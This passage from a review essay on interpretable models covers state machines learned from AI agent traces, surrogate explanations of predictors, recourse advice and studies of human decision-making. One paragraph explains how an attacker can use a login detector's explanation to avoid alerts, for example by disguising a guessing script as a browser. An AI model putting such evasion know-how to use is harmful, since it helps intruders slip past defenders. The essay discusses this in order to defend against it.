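The calculation also leaves out the last step of their method, which deletes most transitions that occur only once. With 693 traces, a transition that appears in 1% of traces has about a 0.1% chance of never occurring and a 0.7% chance of occurring in just one trace. If all 51 transitions were that rare and never repeated within a trace, the bound on the chance of losing at least one would be about 39%. Bringing that bound back to 5% would take about 920 traces. The study built this machine from 1,600, so its result is probably safe.

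The minimum frequency, p, matters more. A step that an agent takes in one run out of a thousand has a 50% chance of being absent from 693 traces. The bound for such steps is ten times higher, at about 6,930. Someone looking for rare but harmful actions needs to choose a p low enough to include them. The bound also assumes that future runs resemble the recorded ones, so it doesn't cover new kinds of task.

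### One machine for four language models

The customer-service data came from agents built on four language models: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For each of the three suites, Cho and colleagues built one machine from all four models' traces, and that machine replayed each model's traces with a fitness of 1.000. They infer that the set of possible transitions depends more on the tools, tasks and prompts than on the language model.

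Perfect fitness is weak evidence for this. Merging states never removes a path, so a machine must reproduce the traces it was built from, except where rare transitions were deleted. A new trace replays if every pair of neighbouring activities in it has occurred somewhere in the log, whichever model produced the pair. Four models that behave quite differently could all fit the pooled machine, because it contains the behaviour of all four.

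A more informative test is to build the machine from one model's traces and replay another model's traces on it. This gave a fitness of 0.962 on the airline suite, 0.972 on retail and 0.990 on telecom. These figures are still high, so the models share most of their transitions. Some of this overlap comes from the test itself, because a tool's result has to follow a call to the tool, and on the airline suite the customer has to answer before the agent can continue.

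The machine still says little about how the models behave, since it records only which activities may follow each other. Suppose the security team tries two language models, A and B, in the agent that handles login alerts. After reading the server's log, they choose the next step at these rates:

| Next step | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Read more of the log | 20% | 20% |
| Block the account | 5% | 60% |
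| Close the alert | 75% | 20% |

A and B both produce the same machine, with perfect fitness. But if the rates stay the same however often the agent reads the log, it blocks the account after about 6% of alerts with A and 75% with B.

Cho and colleagues know that the models differ in their transition frequencies, and their machines store the counts, so comparing the counts would distinguish A from B. But two models with equal frequencies could still follow different rules. One might block accounts with many failed logins, while the other blocks any account that a script has tried to enter. To tell these rules apart, the team would have to give both models pairs of alerts that differ only in the client type.

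Two of the paper's other results suggest that such differences matter. Successful and failed runs on the customer-service suites also produce identical machines. And a failure predictor trained on one model's runs worked less well on another's, with the average AUROC falling from 0.877 to 0.786, so the models apparently fail in partly different ways.

To compare the influence of the language model with that of its tools and prompts, researchers would need to vary both. They could run each model with several sets of tools and prompts on the same tasks, then see whether changing the model or changing the set alters the transition frequencies more. The study replays traces from one dataset on another dataset's machine, and fitness drops to 0.51 or less. But the datasets differ in their tasks and activity names as well as their tools, so this does not isolate the effect of tools or prompts. On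 the present evidence, the four models take mostly the same kinds of step in the same possible orders on these tasks, but it is still unclear whether the tools and prompts shape behaviour more than the model does.

### Letting a language model choose the events

All of these results depend on trace abstraction. Cho and colleagues abstract traces with fixed rules for each dataset. For SWE-agent, they sort 175 commands into seven categories such as "search", "edit" and "run". The rules are easy to check and always give the same result, but someone has to write new ones for every new agent.

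Replay fitness cannot show whether the rules are good. It stayed at 0.999 or above at every level of detail tested, even when SWE-agent's log was reduced to two symbols. With so few symbols, almost every possible pair occurs somewhere in the log. Failure prediction was a better guide because it became noticeably worse on four datasets when the symbols recorded only who sent each message.

*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to categorise the steps in an agent's traces. The model first reads the traces in batches and proposes categories for the agent's actions and for the observations that follow. Different batches produce overlapping categories, so it then merges those with similar meanings. Finally, it goes through each trace again and gives every step one action category and one observation category from the merged list.

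Suppose the alert-handling agent looks up an account and finds six failed logins spread over three connections. Rules based on tool names would record only "read log". A language model might record "check account, repeated failures", which keeps the information that probably determined the next step. But if it recorded "check account, nothing unusual" because no single connection had three failures, the learned model would also leave out the patient attacker.

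ATLAS then applies ALERGIA to the pairs, so two states with the same label can remain separate if different steps tend to follow them. The resulting machine can keep some of the history that merging by last activity removes. It explicitly models the agent together with its environment, because every symbol combines an action with a response. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues suggest related learning algorithms for analysts who want a view centred on the environment.

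The main risk is that nobody knows how stable the categories are. A different language model, or a second run of the same one, could divide the steps differently and produce a different machine. In the published case study, the same language model ran the agent and categorised its traces, so it could repeat its misreadings. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues found that advice drawn from the machines often helped smaller language models with the same tasks. This shows that the machines contain useful information, but it doesn't test how well they describe the original agent. The paper reports no replay of held-out traces. An analyst could start by repeating the categorisation and checking a sample of labels by hand.

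### Learning the required steps from a few successes

*Learning Correct Behavior from Examples* (Sharma, Mittal and Hu, 2026) uses a language model more sparingly. Its traces are screenshots from an agent that operates a computer, and the method must determine when two screenshots show the same state. It settles the clear cases with quick visual measures, such as the share of pixels that changed. For the rest, a language model that can read images judges whether the difference matters, ignoring a new timestamp, for example, but not a new error message.

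The method needs only two to ten successful runs. It merges them into one graph and looks for *dominators*. A state d dominates a state s if every path from the start to s passes through d. Suppose three runs open a text editor and search for a word, and a loading screen appears in two of them. The loading screen is optional because some path to the results avoids it. The main window and the search box are required because every path goes through them. A new run passes if it contains all the required states in the right order and ends in the right state, even if other states occur in between.

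This graph specifies what the agent should do, while the other models describe what it does. Sharma and colleagues learn the specification from examples and count a run that does not fit the graph of required steps as a failure, whereas a trace that does not fit one of Cho and colleagues' machines means that the machine is wrong or incomplete. A perfect specification would therefore include none of the agent's mistakes.

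A graph built from three successful runs was tested on 25 more, 14 of which had failed, and classified them all correctly. But 11 of the failures had the same artificial cause, a missing editor extension, so they were probably easy to detect. The method was less accurate at explaining failures. It identified 8 of these 11 as product faults, and only one of the other three as the agent's own error.

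Sharma and colleagues report an accuracy of 82.2% for the agent's own judgement of whether it had succeeded. This figure is hard to interpret because the paper lists only two runs that the agent misjudged, which would give an accuracy of 92%.

With so few examples, the method can easily treat a common but optional step as required. Suppose the alert-handling agent checks the client type in 80% of its correct investigations, although the check is unnecessary. The probability that three training runs all include this check is 0.8³, or 51%. If they all do, the graph will usually treat the check as required and reject the 20% of correct runs that skip it. With ten training runs, the probability that all include the check falls to 11%.

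## Which decisions each kind of model supports

A readable model can support a decision only if it describes what the decision relies on or will change. Some decisions also need evidence that neither a surrogate nor a state machine contains, such as what would improve a person's situation.

| Decision | Model needed | Check before acting |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy or retrain a predictor | Surrogate of the predictor, to find suspicious behaviour | Query the predictor about each suspicion, and measure its accuracy on true outcomes, group by group |
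| Trust one alert | Local surrogate around that alert | Change one feature at a time and query the predictor, then read the log entries behind the alert |
| Contest an automated decision | Local surrogate around that decision | Query the predictor with the disputed fact changed, and compare its reason with the relevant rules |
| Advise someone on getting a better outcome | Causal model of the outcome | Find evidence that the advice changes the outcome as well as the score |
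| Repair a system | State machine of the system, and a specification | Run the faulty sequence on the system before and after the repair |
| Choose what to monitor | State machine learned from normal traces | Replay new normal traces to count false alarms, and known attacks to count misses |

All of these checks go back to the predictor, the system or the real outcomes. The readable model mostly tells people where to look.

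### Changing the detector or repairing the server

The security team wants to catch the patient attacker, whose twelve night-time sessions never triggered an alert. The attacker stops at two failures, and the two-condition surrogate suggests that the detector needs three to raise an alert at night.

The team could lower the night-time threshold to two failures. If 40 of the unflagged night-time sessions contain exactly two failures, including all twelve of the attacker's, the change would raise the number of alerts from 55 to 95, and 28 of the 40 new ones would be false. The team can decide whether it has time for those. Before changing anything, it should send the detector some night-time sessions with two and three failures to confirm that the detector's threshold matches the surrogate's.

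The attacker can respond by guessing once per connection, which the new threshold would not catch. The server's state machine shows that every disconnection leads back to the state with no failures, which is the underlying problem. The owner can give a programmer the sequence that should have ended in a lock (connect, fail, fail, close, connect, fail) and run it again after the repair. The programmer still has to find the cause in the code. Once repaired, the server locks the account at the third failure, however the attacker spreads them out. The repair would cause ordinary users little trouble, since it would have locked no additional accounts in the week of 100 recorded traces.

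The state machine also shows that the team should monitor failures per account across connections until the repair is ready. The team could also use the seven-state machine from the ordinary week as a monitor. It would flag the attacker, because it has no transition for disconnecting after two failures, but it would also flag an ordinary user who gives up after two wrong passwords. Replaying another ordinary week would show how often that happens.

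### Deciding whether to deploy a predictor

People who see only a surrogate can make the wrong decision about the predictor, even when the surrogate's fidelity is very high. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) tested this with law students and a predictor for bail decisions, which estimated whether a defendant would flee or commit another crime if released. The data covered about 32,000 defendants in the United States.

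Lakkaraju and Bastani first asked 47 students which features such a predictor should and should not use. The students most often rejected race and gender, and most often wanted previous time in jail and missed court dates. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a predictor that used race and gender and ignored the other two. The predictor was a readable set of rules, so some students could judge it directly, while the others saw one of three surrogates. All 41 students in this part said whether they would trust the predictor enough to deploy it.

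| What the student saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The predictor itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Surrogate A | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate B | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Surrogate C | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Surrogates A and C differ in fidelity by less than one percentage point, but they led to opposite decisions. Surrogate C could leave out race and gender because other features in the data carry much of the same information. Lakkaraju and Bastani had told the students that the explanations showed only correlations, but the warning evidently didn't help much.

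With about ten students per group, chance could explain the difference between 70% and 88%, but it is much less likely to explain the gap between these two groups and the others. The students were answering a questionnaire, though, and a court about to buy such a system would probably ask for more than one page of rules.

In a follow-up, six other students could explore different surrogates of the same predictor, including ones that showed how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted the predictor. Six people are too few to establish that exploring different surrogates solves the problem, but using them to examine a specific concern is sensible. An analyst with query access can send the predictor pairs of records that differ only in race. This would reveal direct use of race, but not the use of other features that stand in for it, so the analyst also needs to compare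 error rates between groups.

### Deciding whether to trust one alert

An analyst who gets an alert at three in the morning has to decide whether it is real. A local surrogate can show which features triggered the alert, but the analyst also needs to know what the client did. If those features were the hour and the client type, the next step is to read the session's log entries and find out whose script was running.

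Studies of this decision have mostly compared ways of presenting an explanation. Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, had 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students classify simulated alerts as real threats, harmless anomalies or false alarms. Each alert came with an AI system's recommendation and one of four kinds of explanation. Every participant saw four alerts with each kind of explanation.

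| Explanation | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence level | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 |
| Short written reason | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 |
| What would change the recommendation | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 |
| Confidence level, with an optional written reason | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 |

The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. Participants could use the "what would change" version to test their own understanding, and one called it the clearest way to do so, but it also took the most time and effort. Less experienced participants tended to trust the written reasons too readily.

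These results are only weak evidence about surrogates. The recommendations came from a fixed template for a language model, so the study did not test what happens when a surrogate misdescribes a trained predictor. Every alert came with an explanation, so the study cannot show whether explanations helped. Rajhans works for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software. He describes the study's design advice as preliminary.

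An analyst's working conditions may matter as much as the explanation itself. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, lists three persistent barriers: explanations that are poorly integrated with analysts' tools, formats that do not match the concepts analysts work with, and delays during live investigations. Nadeem and colleagues report that analysts took a full day to get used to even a simple tool that plotted errors and listed the top anomalies. Some analysts are contractually required to review every alert. An explanation can change the order in which they review alerts or the time they spend, but it cannot justify skipping one.

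### Contesting a decision and getting a better one

Suppose the security team starts suspending accounts automatically after an alert, and a customer's backup script loses access because it failed once at two in the morning. The customer might want to show that the suspension was wrong, or to know what to change so that it doesn't happen again. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, distinguish these aims as contestability and recourse. An explanation for contesting a decision has to accurately reflect the predictor, whereas recourse, or advice on how to reverse an unfavourable decision, has to accurately reflect the real-world process that the predictor makes predictions about.

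To contest the suspension, the customer needs to know that the alert depended on the hour and the client type. Two queries can confirm this. The customer can then argue that running a scheduled script at night is not a sign of an attack. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe simplified models as a "do it yourself kit" for explanations, because a trained person can use one to answer such what-if questions without help. They think such models are harder to use than necessary for everyone else, and want researchers to focus on interactive methods that make decisions easier to contest.

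Recourse is more complicated because a person's score can improve without their outcome improving. The usual method is a *counterfactual explanation*, which *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) defines as the closest input to a person's current one that flips the predicted outcome. König and colleagues call the flip in the prediction *acceptance* and the change in the real situation *improvement*. In their example, a hospital admits visitors who are predicted to be unlikely to have Covid. Cough drops may suppress an infected visitor's symptoms and get the visitor accepted, but they don't treat the infection.

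König and colleagues tested how often this happens in simulations where they knew the true causes. In one simulation, a predictor classified job applicants as senior programmers or not, based on their experience, their degree and their activity on GitHub, a website where programmers publish code. The advice to rejected applicants, drawn from counterfactual explanations, was to improve their GitHub profiles, for example by adding more commits (saved changes to code). The predictor accepted all the applicants who followed this advice, but essentially none had become a senior programmer. When König and colleagues refitted the predictor on the same data, it accepted only 76% of these applicants.

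The advice would have been the same with a perfectly faithful surrogate, because a counterfactual explanation depends only on the predictor's outputs. Following such a surrogate can therefore reliably improve people's scores without making them better qualified. However, the improvement rate was zero because König and colleagues set up the simulation so that only experience and education affect skill. Real programmers might learn something from writing more code, though perhaps not from splitting the same work into more commits.

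Their alternative looks for the cheapest action a that makes the real outcome sufficiently likely:

minimise cost(a), subject to P(Y = 1 | do(a), x) ≥ γ

Here Y = 1 is the good outcome, x describes the person now, do(a) means the person carries out action a, and γ is the required probability. The applicants would be told to get a degree or more experience, because only those actions can change Y.

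The person also needs the predictor to recognise the improvement. König and colleagues show when it will. Suppose the predictor accepts anyone with a score above t, and its average score for people who took the action equals their true probability of success, γ. If it accepts a share η of them, their scores can be at most 1, and the scores of the rest can be at most t. Therefore

γ ≤ η · 1 + (1 − η) · t, which gives η ≥ (γ − t) / (1 − t)

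With γ = 0.95 and a threshold of 0.5, the predictor accepts at least 90% of them.

A more abstract simulation gives figures for both methods. Two of its three features affected the outcome, and the outcome affected the third. The results below use a required probability of 95% for the improvement-focused advice.

| Advice | Real improvement | Accepted | Accepted after refitting | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
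| Counterfactual | 17% | 98% | 67% | 2.28 |
| Improvement-focused | 96% | 98% | 98% | 3.32 |

The improvement-focused advice takes more effort to follow, but it remains valid when organisations refit their predictors, which they do regularly. An employer that had promised to honour the counterfactual advice would have to hire people it knew were unqualified.

The drawback is that somebody has to know what causes the outcome. König and colleagues gave their method the correct causal model but acknowledge that such models are rarely available in practice. A causal model can't be derived from a surrogate, which describes only the predictor, or from the predictor's accuracy. When nobody knows the causes, it is more honest to tell people what would change the score and that changing it may not help them in any other way.

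Improvement-focused advice can also be the wrong thing to offer. König and colleagues imagine someone who cannot enter an event because the predictor associates their country of origin with Covid. Advising them to get vaccinated might lower their risk, but it would hide the role of their country of origin. They should see that too, because they could reasonably object to it.

An attacker can use an explanation of the login detector to avoid an alert without improving their behavior. The m-of-n surrogate raises an alert if at least two of its three conditions hold: three failures, midnight to six, and a script. An attacker whose script guesses once per connection at night meets only the last two, so making the script identify itself as a browser removes the alert, though the session is still an attack. Nadeem and colleagues count adversaries as a third group of explanation users and warn that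 some security research accidentally exposes explanations to them. The customer with the backup script should therefore get an explanation of one decision rather than the detector's complete rule.

### Whether reverse engineering serves model users

Nadeem and colleagues classify reverse engineering as support for model users, a group they define broadly to include analysts, developers, operators, domain experts and end-users. When researchers learn a state machine directly from a server's replies, there is often no predictor, and so no model designer in the survey's sense. Almost anyone who reads the state machine then counts as a user, so the classification is true mostly by definition.

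Their examples don't support a stricter version of it. Three of the nine studies they describe under reverse engineering, those of the MegaD botnet, DTLS and browsers, are on their list of works that name no intended reader. The developers who repaired Scandium had also designed the system that its DTLS model described. Surrogates can also serve users, as the rules in Mahdavifar and colleagues' expert system do.

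Which kind of model is useful depends partly on whether the reader can change the target system. A programmer who maintains the login server can use a state machine to repair the faulty counter. An analyst who handles alerts can usually only report the fault, and needs a model that helps with the alerts that arrive before it is fixed.

### How often researchers ask the users

Nadeem and colleagues reviewed over 300 papers and classified 75 representative ones published up to 2022. Of these, 58% were meant to help model users and 22.3% to help model designers. Only 14% included a user study, and the median study had 8 participants. Because the 75 works are a selection, the percentages are rough estimates for the field, but far more works were meant for users than were tested with them. Many developers instead examined a few examples themselves, which takes less effort but makes it easy to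 pick the explanations that worked.

Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, used keywords to find 18,254 papers from across explainable AI. Only 253 contained terms that suggested an evaluation with people, and 128 of those (0.7% of the total) included a human study.

That percentage is probably too low. *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (2024) cites one review that found 220 user studies from 2012 to 2022, more than Suh and colleagues found in their entire search. It cites another in which 22% of 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 reported user studies. The results depend heavily on which papers count as explainable AI, since a keyword search also returns papers that mention interpretability only in passing. Even by the highest of these percentages, more than three-quarters of papers reported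 no user studies.

The same 2024 paper summarises a meta-analysis of 97 user studies, which found that explanations made people more confident that they understood the system. It was unclear whether explanations also increased trust or satisfaction. People's confidence that they understand a predictor is a poor guide to whether they do, as the students who approved the bail predictor show.

### Missing evidence on models learned from traces

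There is even less evidence about whether state machines help people make better decisions. The closest experiment comes from education. *Does Interpretability of Knowledge Tracing Models Support Teacher Decision Making?* (Khalid, Deriyeva and Paaßen, 2025) compared three models that use a student's past successes and failures to predict how the student will do on the next task.

One model, Bayesian Knowledge Tracing, is close to a small state machine. It has two hidden states, "not mastered" and "mastered", and a fixed probability of moving from the first to the second after each task. It infers the current state from the student's results, allowing for lucky guesses and careless mistakes. Another readable model adds up past successes and failures with different weights. The third, a recurrent neural network, gives no estimate of the student's ability.

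Khalid and colleagues first let each model choose tasks automatically for simulated students. Students typically mastered both skills after 6 tasks with the readable models and after 14 with the network. Then 12 university teachers chose the tasks, using information from each model in turn. The teachers had to teach space travel to camels, so that they would not rely on subject knowledge.

| Model | Typical tasks to mastery, chosen automatically | Typical tasks to mastery, chosen by teachers | Teachers stopped too early |
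|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Knowledge Tracing | 6 | 8 | 16% |
| Weighted successes and failures | 6 | 7 | 5% |
| Neural network | 14 | 7 | 3% |

The teachers rated the readable models as more usable and more trustworthy, but their students learned no faster. When they used the network, the teachers more often chose the best task, which trained both skills at once, although nothing on the screen recommended it. Bayesian Knowledge Tracing tended to overestimate the students' progress, and the teachers may have believed its graph.

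The experiment was small, and it didn't isolate the effect of readability, because the three models also made different predictions. The teachers saw a graph of estimated ability rather than a diagram of states. Still, the experiment is a warning that people can prefer a readable model without making better decisions.

Security tools built from traces have had weaker tests. Nadeem and some of the same colleagues had earlier used an automaton learned from intrusion alerts to build attack graphs, which show attackers' strategies and are meant to help analysts choose which alerts to investigate. In the later survey, they list this work among studies that used a qualitative analysis instead of a user study. They also say that reading the water-treatment automaton correctly takes some expertise. *PROVEX* (2025) highlights suspicious steps, such as a web server starting a command shell, in a graph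 of what the programs on a computer did. Its developers judged the explanations helpful based on their own analysis of one attack and feedback from peers.

*ContextBuddy* (2025) measured people's decisions. It learns from recorded investigations which background information analysts looked at, and suggests what to look at for a new alert. In a study of 13 non-experts, accuracy rose by 21.1% and the time per alert fell by 24%. But the participants used the model's suggestions without having to read the model, so an unreadable one might have helped them just as much.

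Traces of expert decisions might also help to train beginners. Holani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models*, infer both an expert's preferences and the rules the expert follows, such as using a second production unit only when the first is busy enough. In three case studies, including a real delivery-routing problem, learning both gave better predictions of the expert's decisions. Better predictions don't show whether a beginner would learn anything from the rules.

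The best evidence that state machines support decisions is indirect. Researchers used the DTLS models to find faults that they could reproduce on the servers, and vendors fixed some of them. But those researchers were specialists who had built the models themselves. It would not be hard to test other people by giving half the participants the login server's state machine and the other half its log, then asking both groups whether particular sequences would end in a lock. If 50% answered correctly with the log and 80% with the state machine, a study would need about 40 people per group, ten times the median study in the survey, to have a good chance of detecting the difference.
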